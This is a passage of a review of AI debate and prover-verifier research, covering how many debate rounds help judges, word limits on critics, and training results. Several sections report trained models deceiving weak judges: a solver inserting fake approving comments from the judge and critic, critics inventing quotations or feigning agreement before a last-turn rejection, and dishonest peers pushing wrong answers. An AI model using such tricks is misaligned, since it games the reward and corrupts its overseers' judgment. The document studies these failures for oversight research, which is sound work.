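The same kind of debate, with three short turns, had mixed effects on language-model judges, which often knew the answers already. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop may be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

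Human judges also benefited from Khan and colleagues' three-round debates. But none of these experiments disproves the argument about last turns. Carro and colleagues didn't train their debaters to win, and a model that has never been rewarded for deceiving a judge may not save its most convincing lie for the last turn.

### The time a debater takes

The time a debater takes to respond can also reveal who is lying, so Michael and colleagues released the speeches in each round together. Otherwise, a judge could have picked the winner from the liar's delay alone, and the result would have been little evidence of whether the arguments helped.

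Psychologists have studied such delays in much simpler tasks. *Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013) asked people to name the colour of a square or lie about it. Lying took longer, and the extra delay was greater when people had two or three false colours to choose from instead of one. A dishonest debater has a similar but larger choice, because they have to compare many possible misreadings and find one that the opponent can't easily refute, while the honest debater can look for the scene that settles the question.

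Slow responses are a weak clue to lying, though. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites a review of 41 studies in which liars took an average of 0.177 standard deviations longer to respond. If response times follow a bell curve, a judge who always picked the slower of two speakers as the liar would be right about 55 per cent of the time. Liars can also be quicker. In *Jumping the gun*, Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) put people through a security check in a virtual airport, and those with something to hide answered faster on the questions they lied about.

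Skilled liars may also learn to hide the delay. According to *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, listeners appear to treat a slow answer as a sign of lying, and good liars control how much they slow down. A debating program could hide the delay perfectly by waiting before it sends an easy answer. If judges relied on timing, training would soon make the clue useless, and until then judges would penalise honest debaters who took time to check their facts. Releasing both speeches together avoids these problems, and the only drawback is that the judge must wait for the slower debater.

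These studies measured spoken answers or single responses, which take seconds. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters wrote whole paragraphs and could log in at any time, so a long gap might also have meant that someone was away.

### What else differed

These experiments differ in too many ways besides the number of rounds for us to conclude that one or two rounds are too few and three are enough.

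| Experiment | Rounds | Judge's access to the source | Judge could ask questions | Accuracy with debate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | 1 | Whole story, 90 seconds | No | 71.7% | 73.3% with excerpts only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 2 | Whole story, 5 minutes | No | 72.2% | 74.8% with excerpts only |
| Michael and colleagues | 2.7 on average | Quoted lines only | Yes | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
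| Rahman and colleagues | 3 | What debaters cited | Yes | 70.1% | 63.2% before the debate |
| Carro and colleagues | 3 | None | No | 57.6% | 41.3% before the debate |

Access to the source is probably the most important difference. Judges who could search the story were right about 70 per cent of the time without any arguments, and could treat the debaters as a distraction. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study began almost every debate close to 50 per cent and had nothing else to rely on, so they would have needed the debaters' help whether the debate had one round or five.

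The experiments also used different baselines, as the last column shows. The two earlier experiments compared arguments with honest excerpts from the story. The third compared debate with a consultant who was lying half the time, which is an easier baseline to beat. Judges in the single-turn debates might also have done better than judges facing a lone consultant, but Parrish and colleagues didn't test this.

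The judges' skills and incentives varied too. Michael and colleagues used experienced debaters who discussed their mistakes in regular meetings, while the judges in the single-turn debates were online workers who earned more by hurrying. The ability to ask questions doesn't seem essential, since judges in Carro and colleagues' study improved without it.

In the debates of Michael and colleagues, the judges chose when to stop, so the long debates are mostly the ones that confused them. Comparing short and long debates therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of an extra round. If accuracy were lower after five rounds than after two, harder questions would explain the drop just as well as longer transcripts would.

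Only the two-turn experiment made a direct comparison. The same judges answered the same questions before and after a counter-argument, and the experiment found no gain. But those judges had the story open, and the first writers didn't expect a reply. To measure the effect of an extra turn, an experimenter would have to hide the source from the judges, assign the number of rounds at random, and tell only half of the debaters which round was the last.

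## Extra turns with language-model judges

A language model can judge a short debate and then a longer one on the same question about a story without being influenced by the first, which a person can't do. Experimenters can therefore test the same model on the same questions with one, two or six rounds of debate. In most of these experiments, the debaters only follow written instructions and aren't trained on the outcome, so they don't learn to use later turns well.

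### Up to six rounds about a story

In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 of their story questions. Both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time. For each speech, a debater wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one.

Language-model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, stayed about as accurate up to the sixth round, but the weaker GPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate after the second. Khan and colleagues interpreted the decline as a sign that the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on. They also attributed it to the honest debater often choosing poor quotations, and expected better quotations to reduce it.

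Debates with more rounds also gave the judge more to read. If the limit stayed at 150 words per speech, a one-round debate had at most 300 words and a six-round debate 1,800. The extra text could have confused GPT-3.5 even in a single round.

Khan and colleagues still chose three rounds for their main experiments, because a debater can then attack in the second round and defend itself in the third. GPT-4-Turbo judged 76 per cent of those debates correctly, against 48 per cent when it saw only the question and the two answers. Adding verdicts helped more than adding rounds. Taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on each debate raised accuracy by about four percentage points.

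In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. The judge asked the consultant a question after each speech, and Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree with whatever the consultant said. Honest and dishonest consultants both became less persuasive, so accuracy could rise only if the dishonest ones became less persuasive by a larger margin. For example, if the honest consultants' win rate fell from 95 to 90 per cent and the dishonest consultants' from 87 to 70, the judge's accuracy would rise from 54 to 60 per cent. A debate judge needs this effect less, because the opponent gives it reasons for doubt from the start.

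In debates, people who read a finished transcript were exactly as accurate as people who could question the debaters after each round. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, seven said that more than three rounds would be useful, and none said that they usually made up their mind after the first round. The six-round test had no human judges, so it can't show whether more rounds would help them.

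### One turn instead of two or three

Debates about stories could be a special case, because the judge depends on quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, logic and images where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Cutting the debates from three turns per side to one had no significant effect on accuracy. The same cut had no significant effect in consultancy, so the rise that Khan and colleagues saw there may not be general.

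The study also compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which Bob read Alice's latest speech before writing his own. The order made no significant difference, even though Bob could answer Alice's last speech and she couldn't answer his. This suggests that the debaters made little use of what they had just read. In the 2018 pixel game, by contrast, the player who moved second won far more often when the liar was free to switch digits.

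The researchers called the result on the number of turns a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. They added that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack the opponent's earlier statements.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model by having it debate copies of itself about stories and rewarding speeches that made the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on verdicts from earlier debates. It was four percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained. It judged one-turn debates as accurately as two-turn debates, even though both sides wrote their first speeches at the same time and could reply to each other only in their second.

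Arnesen and colleagues also separated the value of hearing both sides from the value of letting them answer each other.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate transcripts, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants in one transcript, neither seeing the other's speeches | 75% |
| A two-turn debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points separating debate from a lone consultant appeared without any replies. The other two may not be due to replies either, because the debaters and consultants were trained separately. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while the consultants seemed to quote fewer.

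A sample debate about a family travelling through space suggests why the replies had so little effect. One debater quoted a character's plan to have many children to argue that the family wanted to colonise planets, while the other quoted the grandfather's boast about his hundred million dollars to argue that they wanted money. In the second turn, each opened by saying that the other's argument was "based on a misinterpretation" of the quotation, so a judge who couldn't read the story would learn very little from the exchange.

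### A critique without rebuttals

The newest evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues (2026), who used stronger models and tasks where the judge can see the whole problem. A proposer solved programming, logic and mathematics problems, and a critic read each solution and said whether it agreed and why. The two then exchanged further speeches before a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. To find out what the later speeches contributed, the researchers also tested the judge with only the solution and the opening critique.

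They measured the result by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of solutions the judge labels "correct" that really are correct with the share of correct solutions the judge labels "correct". Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for the label "incorrect". Like the Matthews coefficient, it is low for a judge that approves everything. If 60.8 per cent of solutions are correct, such a judge has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

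The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. "Defence" means further speeches by the proposer with no critic present.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution alone | Solution and defence | Solution and critique | Critique and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
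| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Adding rebuttals changed the score by less than two points in seven of the eight rows. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the opening critique accounted for the whole improvement in the three code and logic pairings where debate clearly beat consultancy. In those pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

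One reason is that a good critique of these solutions leaves little to discuss. The critic could name an input on which the program fails, or a square of the logic puzzle's grid that contradicts the proposed rule. The judge can check either one, and no reply from the proposer can change the result.

The judges also tended to follow the critic. Where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's score as a classifier. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 87.5 per cent when the critic was right and 46.6 per cent when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap arises because harder problems mislead both judge and critic. But if a judge largely copies the critic's verdict, a rebuttal is unlikely to change the judge's decision.

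The rules of this debate made rebuttals even less useful. Critics could agree with the proposer, and most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions, which left nothing to dispute in the later rounds. The proposer's reply matters most when a critic invents a flaw in a correct solution, and these critics seldom did that.

A reader of the June 2026 post objected that the method sounded less like adversarial debate than like "a scaffolded grader", meaning one model that marks work with another's help. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test a zero-sum version. Their result is good evidence that one honest critique is enough on checkable problems, but much weaker evidence about whether one is enough when the critic is trying to win.

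The same reader worried that macro-F1 favours debate over consultancy because it gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions. Debate kept its lead of 13 to 14 points over consultancy in the pairings where it had clearly helped with code and logic. This problem is less likely to affect the finding about rebuttals, which compares two formats that both include a critic.

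Extra speeches could lower judges' scores when there was no critic. In mathematics, all three judges scored 7 to 11 points lower when the proposer defended its solution, because they approved more wrong solutions. Khan and colleagues found that longer consultancies helped, but their judges questioned the consultant instead of only reading its speeches, as the judges did here.

### Four revisions with a dishonest peer

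Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, studied debate without a judge. In the first of five rounds, three models separately answered a mathematics or science problem. In each later round, they read each other's answers and could change their own. In some groups, the researchers told one model to commit to a particular wrong answer, give brief and plausible reasons for it, and never express doubt.

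The table shows how often the honest models were right after each revision. The Llama 70B and GPT-4.1 groups worked on hard competition mathematics, and the Llama 1B group on school arithmetic. The figures leave out the third model when it came from a different family.

| Honest models | Third model | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | another Llama 70B | 44.3% | 42.0% | 41.1% | 42.3% | 41.8% |
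| Llama 70B | honest gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 69.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Llama 70B | dishonest gpt-oss-120b | 43.7% | 34.2% | 24.4% | 21.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | honest gpt-oss-120b | 75.9% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | dishonest gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 75.3% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B | dishonest Gemma 2B | 42.2% | 36.2% | 32.7% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

If the Llama 70B groups had stopped after one revision, they would have kept 95 per cent of the improvement from an honest partner and suffered less than half of the loss from a dishonest one. A tight limit on rounds would therefore have protected the honest side in this setting, although the Llama models would still have done best to ignore a dishonest partner altogether.

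GPT-4.1 lost only two points to the same dishonest model, so the benefit of stopping early depends on who is listening.

Nilayam and colleagues also took the problems that every honest model answered correctly at the start and measured the share that at least one of them got wrong at the end. They report this flip rate for the whole debate, not round by round. The rate was 13.6 per cent with three honest Llama 70B models, so honest models also talked each other out of correct answers. It rose to 30.8 per cent when one of the three was made dishonest, then fell to 6.1 per cent when an honest gpt-oss model replaced one of the two remaining honest Llamas. With three GPT-4.1 models, making one dishonest raised the rate only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent.

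The flip rates show that some models give in to a confident falsehood after hearing it several times. They don't measure how often a judge would change a correct verdict, because these models had to defend or abandon their own answers, whereas a judge starts without a position and hears an opponent challenge the lie.

### Why accuracy stays flat or falls

Weak judges may lose track of long debates. This would explain why GPT-3.5 declined in the story debates. It also fits the one large drop in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, where rebuttals lowered the mathematics score of the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, by five points. The finding in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is consistent with this too, though weak judges can fail for reasons other than length. But losing track can't explain why strong judges stop improving after a round or two.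 It also isn't inevitable for weak judges, since Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal turn helped a weakened judge while the debaters were being trained.

There is less evidence that the dishonest side improves in later rounds. Khan and colleagues proposed this explanation, but in their own data, GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of the dishonest debater's drafts fell from round to round, while its ratings of the honest debater's drafts rose. The dishonest side may have done better in later rounds only with weaker judges.

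More elaborate lies did not clearly raise the flip rate either. Nilayam and colleagues tried four kinds of dishonest message, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and the flip rates were 7.5, 5.4, 5.8 and 10.0 per cent, with no steady trend. This was a weak test, because it used only 100 problems for each kind of message and only GPT-4.1, which the dishonest model had hardly affected in the first place.

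The honest side often fails to add anything. Khan and colleagues read every three-round debate that a human judge got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67 per cent of them, often by repeating quotations from earlier rounds. In 26 per cent, it hadn't properly answered its opponent. Some mistakes had more than one cause. Only 9 per cent of the debates were hard for an attentive judge to follow. These debates needed a good reply, and an extra turn would have helped only if the honest debater had known what to say.

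Models run out of things to say in other kinds of debate too. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models gave each other feedback for one to five rounds, and their final accuracy was highest after one round, at 79.7 per cent. One of the models, Llama 3, did worse in longer debates mainly because it got stuck in loops. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where two models debated questions about cause and effect, 22.6 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's replies were no longer than 100 characters.

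The best explanation for flat accuracy among strong judges is that most of these tasks need only one objection. The results of Elasky and colleagues support this directly, and the debates in *CRAwDAD* show how it depends on the difficulty of the question. The two models agreed at once on 93 per cent of the easiest kind of question. They disputed about a quarter of the hardest kind, and settled most of those disputes in the third round, when the model that had spoken first gave way. Only 148 of 10,112 debates ended without agreement, so resolving all of those correctly through longer debates would have raised total accuracy by just 0.55 per cent. However, these debates had no judge, and two models can agree on a wrong answer.

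### What the theory predicts

In theory, another turn makes a debate more powerful because it allows an objection to the last objection, but not every question benefits. To refute the claim that a program works on every input, Bob needs only one input where it fails, just as he needs only one input to refute the claim that a smaller circuit always matches a larger one. Two turns are enough for such claims, so the theory predicts no gain from a third.

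For judging single answers, Elasky and colleagues recommend a solution followed by one critique. This format also resembles the pointing protocol. A contest program fits on a page, so the debaters don't need the many rounds of halving.

For the story questions, a longer debate should help if it reveals more of the story. But the honest debaters often used their extra turns to repeat quotations the judge had already seen. Their new material was mostly argument, which may have hurt their chances. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when it saw only quotations than when it also saw arguments, because the arguments gave the dishonest side more room to persuade.

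These results therefore neither contradict the theory nor confirm that longer debates can settle harder questions. The debaters in the story experiments wrote arguments meant to persuade, and no rule required each turn to narrow the dispute. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine debate of this kind in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The theory also assumes that debaters play as well as possible, but nothing ensures that a model following a prompt will do so. Nor can the theory explain a decline like GPT-3.5's, because it assumes the judge can ignore any message that adds nothing.

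## Word limits in debate training

Reinforcement learning rewards debaters for winning, which most of the prompted debaters were not. The model writes several responses to the same problem, the judge scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more common. If longer critiques win slightly more often, the model learns to write longer critiques without being told that the judge favors them.

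In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn debates, judges favoured longer arguments by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. If that rate held for longer texts, a trained debater could gain about 24 points by adding 200 words without improving the argument.

A model may also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses more easily than it learns the subject. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of their mathematics problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. They suggest that this is because the judge makes similar errors on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that even a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns. Results from untrained debaters may therefore not hold when debaters are trained, and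 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the same caution about its own findings.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training. It gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward *r* was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

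After training, users see only Alice's solution, so the team doesn't mind if Bob lies, as long as his attacks push Alice towards correct solutions. The main measure of success is how often Alice is right, which can differ from how often the judge is right.

For comparison, the team trained Alice without Bob, and she learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions impersonated the judge or Bob. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile in numerical order at various times of day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon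 or could already have been typed. Alice filled her solution with made-up comments from Bob and the judge approving each step. One comment ended "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted the answer.

The judge also became less careful as training went on. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Alice did not develop these habits when Bob was present and his messages were limited. The table compares the two kinds of training with a third, in which the reward was based on the true answers.

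| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stayed about level |
| True answers | 77.3% | Stayed about level |

Debate recovered 45 per cent of the gap between the first row and the last. That share is uncertain because the gap is only 4.7 points and the last row comes from a single training run. If true answers had given 78.3 per cent, the share would have been 37 per cent.

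The last column matters more than the two-point gain. The team could find each peak because it had the true answers. Without those answers, nobody would know when to stop training, so a model trained without a critic could end up well below its peak.

### Fifty, 100 or 150 words

These results depend on the limit on Bob's messages. In the early runs without a limit, Bob's long critiques won almost every time, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, being right doesn't increase her reward.

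Kenton and colleagues then told Bob to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced his reward if he went over. The limit covered only the text the judge could read. Bob's private reasoning had no length limit, so he could check the whole solution before choosing an objection.

The three word limits gave similar results. Peak accuracy and the course of training varied about as much between limits as between three judge-only training runs that differed only in random seed. But the team ran each limit only once with the same instructions, so they could have missed a small difference between 50 and 150 words. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy held steady, so the length at which Bob takes over is probably above 150 words for this judge.

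Limiting the length of Alice's steps didn't help. In a test without Bob, she had to write her solution as numbered steps, each with a maximum length, and lost reward if she broke this format. Her accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell faster. The team suspects that following the format distracted her from the mathematics. Short steps also do little to protect a judge who doesn't check them.

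### What Bob can't explain in 150 words

Debaters can explain some errors well within the word limit. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest value an expression could take for positive numbers. She found a value at the edge of the range she had worked out, but no positive numbers reach that edge. Bob explained this in about 75 words, and the judge ruled against her.

Other errors take a page of calculation to expose, so the limits could let flawed solutions through, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A short critique can also be ambiguous, as the iceberg debates showed.

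Another experiment suggests that Bob can often tell whether a solution is correct but fail to convince the judge. The team froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to classify her solutions well when rewarded for his own accuracy, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Bob may also have had too little space to explain, which the team could test by repeating the experiment with several word limits.

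A tight limit also doesn't make Bob honest. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely did, because confirming a correct solution earned him no reward. In one debate, Alice correctly found both solutions to a problem about logarithms, and Bob accused her of contradicting herself over a case she had handled properly. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the accusation.

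### A rebuttal for a weakened judge

Kenton and colleagues also tried a third turn, in which Alice answered Bob's critique. With the standard judge, early runs showed no advantage over two turns. They then weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem alone.

With the weakened judge, Alice's accuracy and the quality of the verdicts were both higher with three turns than with two, and higher with two than with Alice alone. Alice became almost as accurate with three turns and the weakened judge as with two turns and the standard judge. This happened even though each training example improved only one randomly chosen turn, so Alice's solution was chosen a third of the time in three-turn debates, compared with half the time in two-turn debates.

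Bob's behaviour helps to explain the result. In two-turn debates before the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and seldom criticised the mathematics. The judge often believed him. A rebuttal lets Alice point out that she never wrote the quoted words, which even a weak judge can check. The standard judge could often detect such false claims by itself, so it needed her reply less.

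This also fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals hardly changed verdicts, since their untrained critics seldom invented flaws. A third turn should help most when the critic has learned to invent flaws and the judge can't check them without help.

But in her rebuttals, Alice used bold type and capitals and accused Bob of misrepresenting her. In one debate, she had solved an equation correctly, and Bob vaguely told the judge to look closely at one of her derivatives. She called his criticism "baseless". She was right, but a trained Alice might also call a sound objection baseless.

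The third turn also gave Alice the last word, which Bob has in a two-turn debate. Some of the benefit may have come from that change rather than from what she wrote. The team told the judge to ignore who spoke last, but a weak model may not follow that instruction.

### When the critic speaks last

In another training experiment, posted on a forum in 2026, the critic spoke last in both the short and the long debates. The short debates had a solution and a critique, and the long ones added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B working on hard school-competition mathematics, and the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

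The proposer's accuracy rose during training in both versions. It ended higher than after training with the judge alone, but lower than after training on true answers. The judge got worse, and after about 50 training steps in the four-turn version, it began to reject far more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whatever its quality. In the four-turn debates, the two extra turns gave it a new way to deceive the judge. It learned to agree first, writing that "the proposal appears correct", and then to declare the proposal incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer had already used its rebuttal and couldn't answer.

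The proposer was able to improve while the judge got worse because training compared eight attempts at each problem with one another, so correct attempts only needed to score higher than wrong ones. Suppose half the attempts are correct, and a harsh judge accepts 20 per cent of the correct ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge's verdict is right only 57.5 per cent of the time, but a correct attempt is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward. If the critic became persuasive enough to win every time, all eight attempts would score zero and the proposer would learn nothing.

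Each message was limited to 768 tokens, or roughly 575 words, as was the private reasoning before it. This critic could therefore write about four times as much to the judge as Kenton and colleagues' Bob, which had a 150-word limit, but it had much less room to reason. A critic that can't find a flaw within 768 tokens can rely on little except its tone, so the reasoning limit may have encouraged the bluffing. A longer limit might not have stopped it, since Bob bluffed too.

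The experimenters blamed the debate rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and always let it speak last. They suggested penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. With a stronger judge, a copy of the debaters' own model, the same problem appeared more slowly and was milder. Each version was trained only once, so the differences in the proposer's accuracy are weaker evidence than the transcripts of what the critic learned to do.

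### Choosing the best of many critiques

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute called best-of-*N*. A model writes many solutions to the same problem, and the experimenters keep the one the judge scores highest. They can also have it write many critiques and keep the most damaging one. Choosing from more candidates exploits the judge's weaknesses more, as longer training would.

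For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 messages and cost about $500. The study covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. In most tests, the judge was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

On the programming problems, picking the solution the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, because the judge preferred convincing but wrong programs. Adding a critic reversed the drop. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs.

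On average, choosing the most damaging critique helped barely more than using an ordinary one. But stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by giving an input on which the program failed.

One of those critiques reached the correct verdict through a wrong calculation. The problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length one, the program's formula gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. A weak critique also calculated 6, concluded that the formula was right in this case, and left the judge 59 per cent confident in the program. The strongest critique, chosen for its effect on the judge, confidently gave the answer as 4. This was also wrong, but it happened to support the correct verdict that the program was faulty, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

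Arcadia Alignment also tested whether debate helped only because the models wrote more. It removed the critic and gave the solver a thinking allowance as long as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but not on Lean proofs. Extra computing time for the solver therefore probably doesn't explain the benefit on programming and puzzles. The test doesn't show how the judge would react to longer critiques, because the extra thinking went to the solver.

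The critics in this study had to do all their reasoning in front of the judge. They often claimed to have found several flaws, realised they were wrong, and only then found a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. Letting critics reason privately before sending a short message, as in the DeepMind experiment, avoids this problem.

The two studies differ on whether the critic needs training. In early tests, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind found that a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Best-of-*N* experiments may not reveal why, because they select among answers to one problem at a time, so the solver can't carry a trick from one problem to the next. A solver trained with reinforcement learning can, and a critic that never changes may never learn to expose the trick. The DeepMind result is therefore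 closer to real training, though it comes from preliminary runs.

### The bias behind the limit

A word limit stops Bob from exploiting the judge's preference for long text, but the preference remains because the judge is frozen during training. If every critique fills its 100 words, winning and losing critiques are the same length, so training doesn't reward length and instead rewards whatever else sways the judge.

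Kenton and colleagues observed that, even under the limits, Bob used bold type and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language, so instructions alone did not make these tricks useless. The team expects debate training to teach players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

Researchers could measure the hidden bias by padding short critiques from the end of training with empty sentences and showing the judge both versions. If the padded versions won more often, the bias would still be there, and relaxing the limit would bring the problem back. Training the judge to give both versions the same verdict would be a more direct remedy, though it would fix only the biases that someone had thought to test.

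A word limit also restricts useful text as much as useless text. The debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained learned to quote more of the story, which a single limit on length would discourage. Separate limits on argument and quotation, like those Michael and colleagues used, would make more sense for tasks like that.

There is some evidence that Bob stopped finding new tricks under the limits. The DeepMind team matched versions of Bob and Alice from different stages of a run with a 100-word limit. After about the first quarter of training, later versions of Bob no longer did consistently better against the same version of Alice. A more capable critic might still find a trick that works in very few words. In one comment, Alice impersonated the judge in only four words, "The judge is convinced".

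## Solution length and checking time in prover-verifier games

Kenton and colleagues did not train their judge, but in a prover-verifier game the verifier trains on the solutions that fooled it. It evaluates one prover at a time, with no opponent to point out flaws, so catching them depends on how well it learns to check solutions.

### Who commits first

In the game that Anil and colleagues defined, a prover sees a case *x* and sends a message *z*, and the verifier then gives a probability for each answer. Each player tries to keep its loss low:

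- verifier's loss = −log *p*(correct answer | *x*, *z*)
- prover's loss = −log *p*("yes" | *x*, *z*)

Suppose the verifier assigns a 90 per cent probability to "yes". If "yes" is correct, both players' losses are about 0.1, so they cooperate. If "no" is correct, the prover's loss is still about 0.1 but the verifier's is 2.3, so they compete.

The prover and verifier can choose their strategies and learn the case in eight orders, which lead to very different results.

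| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier chooses, then the prover, with the case appearing at any point after the verifier's choice (2 orders) | Stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound ones |
| Both choose at once, then the case appears | Complete and sound outcomes are stable, but so is one where the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover chooses, then the verifier, then the case appears | The prover sends uninformative messages |
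| The case appears before the verifier chooses (4 orders) | The verifier can adopt the rule "always give this case's answer" and learns nothing about checking |

A prover that chooses first does worse if its messages are informative. Suppose half of all claims are true. If the messages reveal which ones, the verifier can assign "yes" a probability of 99 per cent on true claims and 1 per cent on false ones, and the prover's average loss is 2.3. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier can only assign 50 per cent to every claim, and the prover's loss falls to 0.7. When the verifier instead commits first to accepting only claims it can check, the prover does best by sending real evidence whenever it has some.

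Training a network to anticipate its opponent's best reply takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn, which is closer to having both choose at once. In the task with the coloured plus sign, the verifier could look at only part of each ten-by-ten image. To test whether it had learned to check the prover's claims, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false claim, and it rejected about 99 per cent when they searched directly for the most convincing messages. A verifier trained with a prover that was always honest rejected none, since its training had included no dishonest messages.

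Freezing the verifier also ruled out the explanation that it succeeded during training because false messages had some telltale feature. A prover that keeps training against a frozen verifier can learn to remove such a feature. The test can't rule out false messages that would fool the verifier but are hard to find.

### Rewards for helping and deceiving

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to school mathematics in 2024. One model from the GPT-4 family played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. A smaller model from the same family was the verifier. Each round had two phases:

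1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover learned to raise its reward against this new verifier.

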